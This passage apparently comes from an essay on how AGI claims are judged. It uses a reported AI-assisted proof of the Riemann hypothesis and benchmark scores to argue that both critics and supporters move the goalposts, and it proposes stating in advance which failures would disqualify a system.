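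The Riemann hypothesis is an unusual case because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that after earlier results, critics could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion is harder to maintain about a problem chosen beforehand. However, people had not chosen it to test whether a machine can do everything an adult can, so someone who never treated it as a test of AGI isn't changing their standard by refusing to treat it as one now.

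Marcus's requirement that an AGI should work without a guide is more doubtful. It is fair to require independence in work that people do independently, such as booking a trip or keeping a shop's accounts. But if a critic first adds the requirement after a machine has helped to solve a problem that no mathematician could solve for 167 years, it does more to preserve the conclusion that the machine is not an AGI than to improve the test.

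Supporters of AGI claims can also move the goalposts, by making the target smaller. Story makes this complaint about the *Nature* essay, whose definition covers almost everything people can do with their minds but excludes tasks that involve a body. Developers do something similar when they report a model's best scores and leave out the tests it did poorly on. Both sides can avoid this by writing down, before the next model is tested, which failures would disqualify a system and what results would count as fixing them. For example, anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra's 65% on HiL-Bench is a reason not to call it AGI should say what score would be high enough.
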